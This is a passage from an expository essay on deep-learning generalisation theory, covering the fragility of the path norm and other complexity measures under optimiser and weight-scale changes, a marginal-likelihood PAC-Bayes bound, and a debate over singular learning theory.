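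A measure's failure on small image classifiers supports a broader conclusion than its success does. If the spectral-norm bound gets the effect of depth backwards on CIFAR-10, it cannot be a correct guide to depth for all networks. A success for sharpness on the same networks supports a claim about networks of that kind, but does not show that sharpness will rank transformers correctly. Nakai and colleagues explicitly exclude transformers, larger datasets and modern training methods from their conclusions.

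The 2020 studies compared generalisation gaps, but a language model that sees most of its text only once has hardly any gap to rank. A similar experiment on language models would have to predict the test loss itself, as scaling laws do, or study a stage of training in which the model sees a small dataset many times, such as fine-tuning on a few thousand examples. Researchers could still ask which model will have the larger gap after fine-tuning. The sharpness measures would first need a new definition, because their usual threshold of 10% training error assumes a classifier that gets nearly every training example right.

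## What a measure should ignore: weight scale and small training changes

The ranking experiments tested whether a measure changes in the right direction when the generalisation gap changes. They provide little evidence about how a measure behaves when the gap stays the same, because Dziugaite and colleagues discarded pairs of networks with nearly equal gaps. Engineers can often change the learning rate or switch to another optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes) with little effect on test error. Zhang and Louis, who studied such cases, argue that a good measure should then change little too. They call many existing measures fragile because these training changes can shift the measures' values by orders of magnitude or reverse their trends.

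### The path norm

Their main example is the path norm, one of the better measures in the earlier rankings. It is based on the products of squared weights along every path from an input to an output. Zhang and Louis take the square root of their sum:

path norm = √( Σ over paths of w₁² × w₂² × … × w_L² )

where w₁, …, w_L are the weights on a path through L layers. They also divide the sum by n, the number of training images, before taking the root. Nobody has to list the paths. Squaring every weight, feeding in an input made up entirely of ones and adding the outputs gives the same sum.

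In a network of rectified linear units, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next leaves every output the same. The path norm also stays the same, because each path contains one doubled weight and one halved weight, but the sum of squared weights would change. Many researchers therefore regard the path norm as the strongest norm-based measure. It is useless as a numerical bound for large networks, since *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) found that one version was 30 orders of magnitude too large for standard ResNets. The path norm is therefore useful only if it follows the right trends.

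### Changing one training setting

Zhang and Louis trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on 100 to 50,000 FashionMNIST images. They used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, which carries part of each step into the next, and Adam, an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight.

| Training method | Path norm as the training set grows |
|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum, learning rate 0.01 | Starts near 100,000 and falls steadily |
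| Adam, learning rate 0.01 | Stays much smaller, near 0.1, with no steady trend |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | Starts between 100,000 and 1,000,000 and falls about 10,000-fold |

The test error hardly depended on the training method. Dividing by √n accounts for only a 22-fold fall over this range, so most of the 10,000-fold fall must come from the weights.

The choice of optimiser also changed the shape of other measures' curves. For a DenseNet-121, another image network, the distance of the weights from their starting values fell and then rose with Adam, but fell steadily with momentum.

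A measure used only for ranking can have any units, so the size of these swings is not a fault in itself. For a ResNet-50 trained on 10,000 MNIST digits, the path norm even ranked the two optimisers correctly. The test error was 2.2% and the path norm 2,980 with momentum, compared with 1.6% and 0.17 with Adam. But a 17,000-fold difference in the measure is hard to interpret when the errors differ by 0.6 percentage points. For a fully connected network on the same task, the ranking was wrong. Its error stayed between 3.1% and 3.4% across four training methods, and the method with the lowest error had the largest path norm, almost five times the smallest.

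The change in trend is more damaging. The networks in both rows of the table improved equally with more data, but their path norm fell only in the first row. This contradicts the explanation that the first row alone might suggest, that networks generalise better with more data because their path norm falls.

Zhang and Louis suggest an explanation based on linear regression, where they can calculate how the norm of the solution depends on the amount of data. As the amount of data increases, the same norm can keep growing or level off, depending on the training method's inductive bias. They think optimisers may affect the path norm of deep networks in a similar way, but they have not proved it.

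### Drift after a perfect fit

A measure can also keep changing long after the network labels every training image correctly. The ResNet-50 reached that point after about 27 passes through the data with momentum and 114 with Adam, both at a learning rate of 0.01. The path norm then declined slowly from about 500 with momentum, while with Adam it rose from about 0.01 to 1 during training and was still rising after that point. Test error remained on a similar scale.

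The likely reason is the loss function. Networks usually train on cross-entropy, which penalises even a correct prediction if the network gives it a probability below 1. Once all the predictions are correct, training can reduce this loss further by making the outputs larger, which pushes the probabilities towards 1 without changing any prediction. Adam seems to amplify this growth, and momentum seems to restrain it.

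Because of this drift, it matters at what point in training researchers compute a measure. Zhang and Louis recommend comparing networks at the same milestone, such as the first perfect score on the training data. They also propose switching optimisers just after that point. If the measure then starts to drift the other way while the test error stays the same, the drift comes from the optimiser and is not evidence about generalisation. The two large ranking studies avoided some of this problem by stopping training at a set loss.

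### Larger weights, same function

In all these experiments, the networks being compared might have learned slightly different functions. A cleaner test changes the weights during training but provably leaves the function alone. It relies on normalisation layers, which most modern networks contain. A normalisation layer rescales the signals passing through it to a standard average and spread. If the weights just before it are ten times larger, the signals are ten times larger, and the layer divides the factor out again. When every trained layer has a normalisation layer after it and the output layer is fixed, multiplying all the trained weights θ by any positive number c has no effect on the function f:

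f(cθ) = f(θ)

Multiplying the weights θ by c leaves the loss unchanged but divides the gradient by c, because a step of a given length changes the direction of a longer weight vector less.

Now consider ordinary training with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step. With learning rate η and decay strength λ, one step without momentum gives

θ_new = ρθ − ηg, where ρ = 1 − ηλ

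Suppose that a second run has no weight decay and its weights are currently cθ. It uses the same images for this step, but with learning rate c²η/ρ. Its new weights are

cθ − (c²η/ρ)(g/c) = (c/ρ)(ρθ − ηg) = (c/ρ) θ_new

These are a multiple of the first run's new weights, so the two networks still compute the same function, but the multiple has grown from c to c/ρ. If both runs start from the same weights and the second increases its learning rate in this way at every step, its weights after t steps are ρ^(−t) times as large as the first run's. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005, the second run's weights are 148 times as large after 100,000 steps, and its learning rate has grown about 22,000-fold. The two runs make the same predictions at every step, apart from rounding errors.

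Li and Arora (2019), in *An Exponential Learning Rate Schedule for Deep Learning*, discovered this equivalence and proved a version with momentum. They successfully trained a 32-layer residual network while increasing the learning rate by 48% with each pass through the data. Zhang and Louis adapted the construction by keeping some weight decay and reducing it over time to control how fast the weights grow. They trained a fully connected network with normalisation layers on MNIST at a range of growth rates. The test error stayed close to 10%, while the path norm and several PAC-Bayes measures rose by many orders of magnitude.

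The path norm fails here because the weights grow in every trained layer and none shrink to compensate. With three trained layers, making all their weights ten times larger multiplies the path norm by 1,000.

The failure of the PAC-Bayes measures is more surprising. One of them, which had looked fairly stable in the other experiments, depends mainly on the ratio of the weights' norm to the amount of random noise they can tolerate. Weights that are ten times larger should tolerate ten times as much noise, which would leave the ratio unchanged. The measure may fail because the fixed output layer does not become more tolerant of noise as the other layers grow. If so, adjusting how the measure adds noise might fix it.

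In 2017, Laurent Dinh and colleagues made a similar argument about sharpness by rescaling the layers of a trained network so that its sharpness changed but its function did not. *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations* (2026) extends the argument to measurements of a network's internal representations. As with the support vector machine, a defender can answer that nobody rescales weights after training. This reply is weaker against the growing learning rate, because training itself then produces the large weights, and the learning rate is one of the hyperparameters that theories of generalisation are supposed to cover. A defender could still exclude such an unusual schedule from a theory's scope, but not the drift that Adam produces at ordinary settings.

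### A score for instability

To compare many measures at once, Zhang and Louis defined an instability score. They take all pairs of networks with the same architecture and dataset whose test errors differ by at most one percentage point. If C and C′ are the values of a measure for the two networks in a pair, then

instability = median over pairs of |ln C − ln C′|

A score of 0.69 means the measure typically differs by a factor of two between networks with almost equal errors. A second score uses only pairs of networks with different hyperparameters and subtracts the typical difference between networks that differ only in random seed.

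They used three architectures and two datasets, with seven learning rates, two optimisers, two stopping rules and eight random seeds. The middle columns below give medians over the six combinations of architecture and dataset. The last column is for Network-in-Network, the architecture used in both large ranking studies.

| Measure | Instability | Typical factor | Typical factor, Network-in-Network on CIFAR-10 |
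|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.00 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| PAC-Bayes, noise relative to weight size | 0.08 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| PAC-Bayes, equal noise in all weights | 0.52 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Norm of all the weights | 0.90 | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Path norm | 1.07 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Product of spectral norms | 65 | about 10²⁸ | 38 |

The path norm varies much less for Network-in-Network than for the deeper networks. For a ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, it typically differed by a factor of more than four. Its good results in the earlier rankings may therefore depend partly on the architecture.

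The number of parameters has a perfect stability score because it can't change when the architecture is fixed. For the same reason, it can't predict which of these networks will do better. Zhang and Louis regard stability as necessary for a useful measure but not sufficient, and note that their own preferred bound is stable largely because it ignores the optimiser. The argument for that bound depends on how well it follows differences between datasets.

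Another weakness is that taking a root of a measure changes its score, although multiplying the measure by a constant does not. The fiftieth root of the product of spectral norms ranks all networks exactly as the product does, yet its instability is 1.3 instead of 65. Much of the large figure in the table comes from multiplying the norms of many layers, since a threefold change in each of 50 layers changes the product by a factor of about 10²⁴. A fairer score would divide the spread among networks with equal errors by the spread among all the networks. Taking roots would not affect this score. For the number of parameters it would be zero divided by zero, which is appropriate because that measure can't distinguish between these networks.

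### Optimisers that learn different functions

Zhang and Louis consider the objection that a measure ought to be sensitive to the optimiser, because the optimiser helps determine what a network learns. *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case for that premise. In one example, small networks learned three versions of MNIST in turn, each with its pixels shuffled differently. Networks trained with the Shampoo optimiser forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with gradient descent or a variant of Adam. Their internal representations also used fewer dimensions, even when all the networks started from the same weights. Pascanu and colleagues describe their examples as closer to thought experiments than to a systematic study.

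Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) provide more extensive evidence in *Same Error, Different Function*. They trained networks to forecast how much share prices would fluctuate, comparing three optimisers on four architectures with 564,795 held-out observations. In eleven of twelve comparisons, two networks with the same starting weights and data order but different optimisers ended up further apart than repeated runs of either optimiser. Their predictions differed by 5–17% of the typical forecast error, although the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it. Such differences may be unusually easy to find in noisy financial data, where simple linear models did about as well as the networks.

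In reply, Zhang and Louis agree that optimisers can change the learned function and that a measure should detect changes that matter. They object to measures that change a lot while the test error and the predictions stay almost the same. They say their comparisons guard against real changes in the function, either by using checkpoints with matched predictions, such as the first with a perfect score on the training data, or by using the growing learning rate.

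The first safeguard is weak because two networks that label all the training images correctly can still disagree on new ones. The share-price experiment shows that even equal test errors do not guarantee similar predictions. The experiments that swap optimisers therefore don't establish that the function stayed the same, and only the growing learning rate does.

Those experiments still count against measures meant to predict risk. If two networks have the same risk, a measure that assigns them very different risks is wrong about at least one of them, even if the networks compute different functions. The objection better defends measures with other purposes, such as predicting how much a network will forget. It also helps defend bounds, since a valid bound may be tight for one network and loose for another with the same risk.

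### Measures that correct for scale

A second objection is that better definitions have already solved the problem. Researchers have, for example, measured sharpness relative to the size of each weight and used the whole distribution of margins instead of the smallest. Zhang and Louis reply that they tested corrected measures of this kind and the trends still changed. But their own scores partly support the objection, since measuring noise relative to weight size reduced the typical variation of the PAC-Bayes measure from 68% to 9%.

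Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, tested whether correcting for scale improves predictions. They combined sharpness relative to weight size with one of several measures of complexity. Among pairs where one network was both less sharp and less complex, they counted how often that network had the larger generalisation gap. Across four pooled architectures, this happened in 30% of such pairs when complexity was measured by the norm of the weights, 37% with the path norm, and only 2% with the function norm. The function norm measures the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of images, so it depends only on the function the network computes.

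The path norm did worse than the norm of the weights, even though compensating changes between layers don't affect the path norm. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) similarly treats this invariance as necessary but not sufficient. The invariance may not be necessary for a theory with a limited scope. In a residual network trained by gradient descent with weight decay, the norm of the weights did about as well as the function norm. Cheng and colleagues suggest that weight decay keeps the layers' scales balanced, so the norm of the weights still reflects the function.

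The function norm is not a complete solution either. Its contradiction rate was 31% for a wide residual network without normalisation layers. Cheng and colleagues also define the gap by the loss instead of the share of wrong labels. Doubling all of a network's outputs doubles the function norm and changes the loss, but leaves every label, and so the risk, the same. A measure of risk should therefore ignore the doubling, even though a measure of loss should respond to it.

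These objections leave only Zhang and Louis's rule that a measure should respond when the learned function changes and not otherwise. For a theory of risk, "the function" means the labels the network assigns. Researchers can check whether a training change has altered these labels by counting how often two networks disagree on new images. This requires no labelled data and is more informative than comparing test errors.

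The rule also settles a small part of the dispute about which details are irrelevant. If a network's normalisation layers cancel the scale of its weights, a theory of risk can leave out that scale without losing any precision.

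## What a theory must keep: the data and the architecture

A theory can leave out the scale of the weights without losing anything, but other omissions do more harm. VC theory ignores the data and the training method, and the random-label experiment showed how much this weakens it. It is less clear whether a theory can omit the optimiser or when training stops, and two lists of requirements for theories of generalisation partly differ on this.

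### Two lists of requirements

In *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, Guillermo Valle-Pérez and Ard Louis set out seven requirements for a theory. Its predictions should reflect how error changes with the dataset, the training-set size, the architecture and the optimiser. They should also be close to the true error, efficient to compute and backed by a theorem whose assumptions hold. Valle-Pérez and Louis expect the priorities to vary with the use. Someone choosing an architecture cares most about differences between architectures, while someone deciding whether to collect more data cares most about training-set size. Because priorities vary, they don't judge theories only by average or worst-case performance.

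Satrajit Chatterjee and Piotr Zielinski also list seven requirements in *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning*. They took three of them from Nagarajan and Kolter.

| | 2020 list (Valle-Pérez and Louis) | 2022 list (Chatterjee and Zielinski) |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Predict more error on harder data | Explain both success on real data and memorisation of random data |
| Training-set size | Follow the fall in error | Predict a smaller gap with more data |
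| Architecture | Follow differences between architectures | Explain why wider or deeper networks do better |
| Optimiser and batch size | Follow their effects | Do not rely on the randomness of small batches |
| Stopping time | No separate requirement | Use one explanation for early stopping and full training |
| Type of unit, loss or task | No requirement | Do not depend on one type |
| Idealised networks | Permitted | Excluded |

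The lists agree about the data, the size of the training set and the architecture, but differ on the optimiser. Valle-Pérez and Louis want a theory to predict the effects of batch size and learning rate. Chatterjee and Zielinski point out that networks also generalise well when every step uses all the training data, and that careful experiments found no clear link between batch size and the generalisation gap.

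Both can be right if the optimiser has an effect but the effect is small. When Zhang and Louis changed the optimiser in one MNIST experiment, for example, the test error changed by only 0.6 percentage points. Valle-Pérez and Louis separate the question of why overparameterised networks generalise at all from how to improve a network that already does. A theory that leaves out the optimiser can answer only the first question.

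Every difference a theory must account for adds to the information it requires, but Dziugaite and colleagues prefer theories that require less. This conflict is hard to settle until someone states how precise the theory must be. A theory that only has to be accurate to within five percentage points could ignore the optimiser in the MNIST example, but it would still have to distinguish real labels from random ones.

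The ban on idealised networks seems too strict. It would exclude the infinite-width formula for kernel regression, which gave good predictions for networks only 20 units wide. Chatterjee and Zielinski object that the infinite limit still leaves unexplained why kernel regression succeeds on real data and fails on random data. But the kernel formula does explain this, by how well the target matches the kernel's eigenfunctions.

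Their own theory brings in the data through gradients, the directions in which individual training examples push the weights. They illustrate it with a linear model that has six weights, all starting at zero, and four training examples. Each training example has its own feature. In the "real" version of the data, the examples also share a sixth feature that predicts the label. Gradient descent averages the four gradients, so the weight on the shared feature grows four times as fast as the weight on each individual feature. Training ends with a weight of 0.8 on the shared feature and 0.2 on each individual one. For a new example whose correct value is −1, the model then predicts −0.8. The "random" version has no shared feature, and the model fits the training data just as well but predicts 0 for the new example.

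Chatterjee and Zielinski found that gradient agreement differed greatly between real and random datasets for several image networks. But a network can memorise random data in only a few layers while the gradients in its other layers still agree, so agreement measured over the whole network can be high despite the memorisation.

### Three datasets with nearly the same score

Zhang and Louis tested whether a standard PAC-Bayes measure can recognise how hard a dataset is. They trained a ResNet-50 on increasing numbers of images from MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, with the same hyperparameters for all three. The measure was the PAC-Bayes one with equal noise in all weights:

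measure = √( (‖w‖²/(4σ²) + ln(n/δ) + 10) / n )

Here ‖w‖ is the norm of the weights, σ is the amount of random noise they can tolerate, and n is the number of training images. The test error fell fastest on MNIST and slowest on CIFAR-10, with three clearly separate curves, but the measure's three curves were nearly identical. Replacing Adam with gradient descent with momentum raised them slightly but did not separate them.

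The data affect this formula only through n, ‖w‖ and σ. If the ratio of ‖w‖ to σ is about the same for every dataset of a given size, so is the measure. The measure might help an engineer compare networks trained on a single dataset. But its decline with more data can't explain why the error falls, because it declines at the same rate whether the error falls quickly or slowly.

How the measure responds to harder data depends on the training method. As Zhang and Louis randomised more of the labels, it rose from about 3.6 to 4.7 with Adam at a learning rate of 0.01. At a learning rate of 0.001 it followed a shallow U-shape, and with momentum it stayed between about 12 and 13.

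### The probability that random weights fit the labels

Zhang and Louis contrast this measure with Valle-Pérez and Louis's bound, which depends on the marginal likelihood. This is the share of networks with randomly drawn weights that label every training image correctly without any training. The share is tiny, but if it is relatively large, the architecture already favours functions that suit the data.

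The bound applies to tasks with two labels that some available function can label perfectly. Let C be the set of functions that label all n training examples correctly, and P(C) the probability that random weights produce one of them. Draw a function h from C, with the chance of each function proportional to its probability under random weights. In *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, the theorem states that

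−ln(1 − R(h)) < ( ln(1/P(C)) + ln n + ln(1/δ) + ln(1/γ) ) / (n − 1)

where R(h) is the risk. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over training sets and, for each such set, at least 1 − γ over the draw of h.

Suppose P(C) is 2^−1000 and there are 10,000 training examples. With δ and γ both at 5%, the numerator is 693 + 9 + 3 + 3 = 708. Dividing by 9,999 gives 0.0708, so the risk is below 1 − e^−0.0708, or about 7%. The general description-length formula would give a bound of 19% for a network with a 1,000-bit description and no training errors. The marginal-likelihood bound is tighter because it covers only functions that make no training errors. This restriction removes the square root, as it did for linear classifiers.

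The bound works because a bad function, meaning one with a risk above 7%, labels all 10,000 fresh examples correctly with a probability below e^−708. On average, bad functions that fit therefore make up less than e^−708 of all random draws, while all the functions that fit make up 2^−1000, or about e^−693. Among the draws that fit, good functions outnumber bad ones by a factor of millions, which is enough to allow for an unlucky training set or an unlucky draw.

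The bound is also sensible for random labels. There are 2^10,000 ways to assign one of two labels to each of 10,000 images, and their probabilities add up to 1. So for most of them, P(C) is about 2^−10,000 or less, and the bound is about 50% or more.

A probability like 2^−1000 is too small to estimate by drawing random networks and counting those that classify every image correctly, so Valle-Pérez and Louis used a property of extremely wide networks. If the weights of such a network are random, its outputs for any set of images approximately follow a joint normal distribution, known as a Gaussian process. The two researchers estimated the covariances of this distribution from randomly initialised networks, then used a second approximation to find the probability that every output falls on the correct side of the decision boundary.

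### What the bound tracks

Valle-Pérez and Louis compared the bound with the test errors of 19 architectures on five image datasets, with the classes merged into two. It rose as they randomised more labels. With enough training data, it usually predicted correctly on which datasets the networks would do better. It also followed the rate at which error fell with more data, which depended mainly on the dataset. Among architectures, it correctly predicted that a convolutional network would do best with average pooling, worse with maximum pooling and worst with no pooling. (Pooling summarises neighbouring signals in one number.)

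Zhang and Louis later found that the bound ranked MNIST, FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10 correctly and reproduced the different slopes of their error curves. They calculated the bound for two-class versions of the datasets, so the comparison with the PAC-Bayes measure is not exact, but the contrast is large.

They also shuffled the pixels of MNIST images, which separates the effect of the data from that of the architecture. A fully connected network treats all pixel positions alike, so shuffling every image the same way should make no difference. Its test error stayed at about 3% and the bound at 14.2%. For a ResNet-50, which relies on neighbouring pixels, the same shuffle raised the error from about 1.4–2.5% to 4.1–6.0%, and the bound from 10.1% to 17.0%. Shuffling each image independently at random, which destroys the pattern, raised both networks' errors to between 44% and 50%, and the bounds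 to just over 50%.

The order of the pixels therefore matters for one architecture but not for the other. Because facts about images alone cannot determine whether pixel order matters, a theory has to include the relation between the data and the architecture.

The bound follows the data so well because the marginal likelihood is a product of the probabilities of predicting each label from the earlier ones. P(C), the probability of fitting all n labels, is the probability of getting the first one right, times the probability of getting the second right given the first, and so on. When errors are rare, ln(1/P(C)) is roughly the sum of the error probabilities at each step, so dividing it by n gives the average error over the learning curve so far.

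Valle-Pérez and Louis proved a version of this for large n. If the error falls in proportion to n^−α, with α between 0 and 1, the bound exceeds it by a constant factor. Under a further assumption, the factor is 1/(1 − α), which is 2 for α = 0.5 and 1.25 for α = 0.2.

This makes the bound resemble a series of small tests on the training labels. It needs no held-out data, but P(C) in effect measures how well an infinitely wide version of the network would learn the dataset. The bound's success shows that trained networks of ordinary width learn these datasets in a similar way. This is a substantial finding, but the bound alone does not explain why the infinitely wide version does well.

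### What the bound leaves out

The bound has the same value for every optimiser, so it fails one of Valle-Pérez and Louis's own requirements. The theorem covers only functions drawn at random from those that fit the training data, whereas gradient descent might find some of them more often than random drawing would. Valle-Pérez and Louis cite experiments by Chris Mingard and colleagues in which stochastic gradient descent found functions with roughly the same probabilities as random drawing. These results support using the bound for trained networks but do not prove that it applies to them.

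The Gaussian-process approximation has no guaranteed accuracy, so the values calculated with it are not guaranteed either. It also assumes infinitely wide networks, so it can't predict the effect of width. The amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of training examples, which in practice limits the calculation to about 100,000 examples.

Keeping the covariances fixed during training leaves out feature learning, which is a more serious omission. Zhang and Louis acknowledge that learned features can strongly affect how fast the error falls on some datasets. They treat the bound as a reference point and suggest repeating their tests where feature learning matters. If the bound no longer tracked the error in those tests but a measure computed from the trained weights did, that would be evidence that a theory should include facts about the trained network.

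Judged by Chatterjee and Zielinski's list, the bound does well on data and independence from batch size. But it relies on an idealised network, and it can't explain early stopping because it requires zero training error.

### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory approaches the same problem through the geometry of the weights. In a conventional statistical model, different parameter values give different predictions, but a neural network is singular, which means, among other things, that many weight settings can compute the same function. The theory treats training as Bayesian learning, which starts with a prior distribution over weights and shifts probability towards those that fit the data.

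The central quantity in singular learning theory is the learning coefficient λ, also called the real log canonical threshold or RLCT. It describes how the total prior probability of the weight settings whose expected loss is within ε of the best shrinks with ε, which is roughly as ε^λ. With two weights and an excess loss of w₁² + w₂², these settings fill a disc of area πε, so λ is 1. If the excess loss is only w₁² and w₂ has no effect, they fill a strip of width 2√ε, so λ is 1/2. A conventional model with d parameters has λ = d/2, and redundant parameters lower it.

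When the number of training examples n is large, the average excess loss of Bayesian predictions is about λ/n. In a conventional model, λ is half the number of parameters, so a model with a million parameters and 100,000 examples would have an excess loss of about 5 in natural-log units, which is very poor. A singular model of the same size with λ = 1,000 would have an excess loss of about 0.01. The number of parameters therefore doesn't determine how well a singular model generalises.

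### Skalse's objection

*My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (Skalse, 2023) argues that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise. A network's inductive bias depends on the prior over its weights and on the map from weights to functions. In Skalse's view, the theory abstracts away from both, so it can't show that a low learning coefficient (λ) goes with a simple function.

The post's example is a learner with 15 parameters that fits polynomials:

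f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

The learner's only training example is the point (1, 1), which the constant 1 and x⁴ both fit. The constant is the more plausible guess. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lower λ because more changes to the parameters leave it unchanged, so the learner would prefer the more complicated function.

The example does not quite work, because λ is the same for both functions. If the loss covers many values of x, both functions leave ten of the fifteen parameters free, and λ is 5/2. If it covers only x = 1, λ is 1/2. But a smaller model supports Skalse's general point. With f(x) = θ₁³ + θ₂x and a loss over many values of x, λ is 1 for the constant 1 and 2/3 for the function x. Cubing θ₁ keeps the constant term near zero over a wider range of θ₁, which favours x. The coefficient λ therefore depends on how a model represents a function, and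 a simpler function can have a higher λ.

In the comments, the mathematician Daniel Murfet accepted that such models exist. He replied that λ measures how much information it takes to refine a nearly correct weight setting within a particular model, and was never meant to measure the simplicity of a function in itself.

Murfet then said that the theory comes close to explaining how overparameterised models can generalise at all, subject to doubts about infinite data and the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent. But he said it is far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise on natural data. Skalse agreed that this was exactly the criticism.

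They still disagree about how much the theory contributes. Murfet argues that it reduces the second question to why networks have a low λ, a low best loss and a low value of one further quantity on natural data. Skalse accepts that the reduction is non-trivial but would rather study the map from weights to functions directly. According to Skalse, random weights are much more likely to produce simple functions than complicated ones, and gradient descent roughly samples from the functions that fit. The same idea underlies the marginal-likelihood bound.

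Patrick Forré, of the University of Amsterdam, objected in the comments on *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that λ is calculated from the data distribution, the prior and the map, so the theory does not ignore them. This is correct, but the general theorem doesn't give the value of λ for a particular network and dataset.

Another commenter suggested why λ might be low for simple data. Suppose a network with three hidden units generated the data and a network with four is trained on them. The larger network can copy one of its units and divide that unit's output weight between the two copies in any proportion. This freedom lowers λ, and it would disappear if the data needed all four units. On this argument, λ is low for functions that small networks can compute. As Skalse replied, the argument explains success on real data only if such functions describe the world well.

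### Learning with limited data

Skalse also objects that the theory's main results concern infinite data, where good generalisation is unsurprising. Chatterjee and Zielinski make a similar point about asymptotic results in general. Even the simplest classical bound, which counts the possible networks, becomes useful with enough data. For a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million 32-bit weights, this bound would require some 28 billion images to guarantee a gap below ten percentage points between training and test accuracy. That is over 20,000 times as many images as ImageNet contains.

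The marginal likelihood gives a way to check how close real networks are to the limit. For large n, singular learning theory approximates the negative logarithm of a model's marginal likelihood by

nL + λ ln n

where L is the best achievable loss. If L is zero, this grows only logarithmically, and the excess loss falls as 1/n. Error curves for real networks usually fall more slowly. Nagarajan and Kolter's MNIST error, for example, fell as about n^−0.43. Loss and error rate are different quantities, but this suggests that a single fixed λ does not describe networks at practical sample sizes.

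*SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises a related concern that, in models with many parameters, the approximation's error at finite n could be very large, possibly exponential in the number of parameters. A defender of the theory replied to Skalse that this has to be tested by experiment, and that the formula had worked surprisingly well in small models with modest amounts of data. The discussion left open whether it works for large language models.

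The same formula suggests a use for the theory that does not depend on reaching the limit. Suppose one region of weights has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10, while another has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 50. With little data, the first has the lower total and so the higher probability. At about 43,000 examples the second becomes more probable, and the learner switches to a more accurate but more complicated solution. Murfet expects the theory to be most useful for understanding such sudden changes, and Skalse agrees that it may help there. Episode 31 of the podcast *AXRP* (2024), an interview with Murfet, covers these transitions and methods for estimating λ in trained networks.
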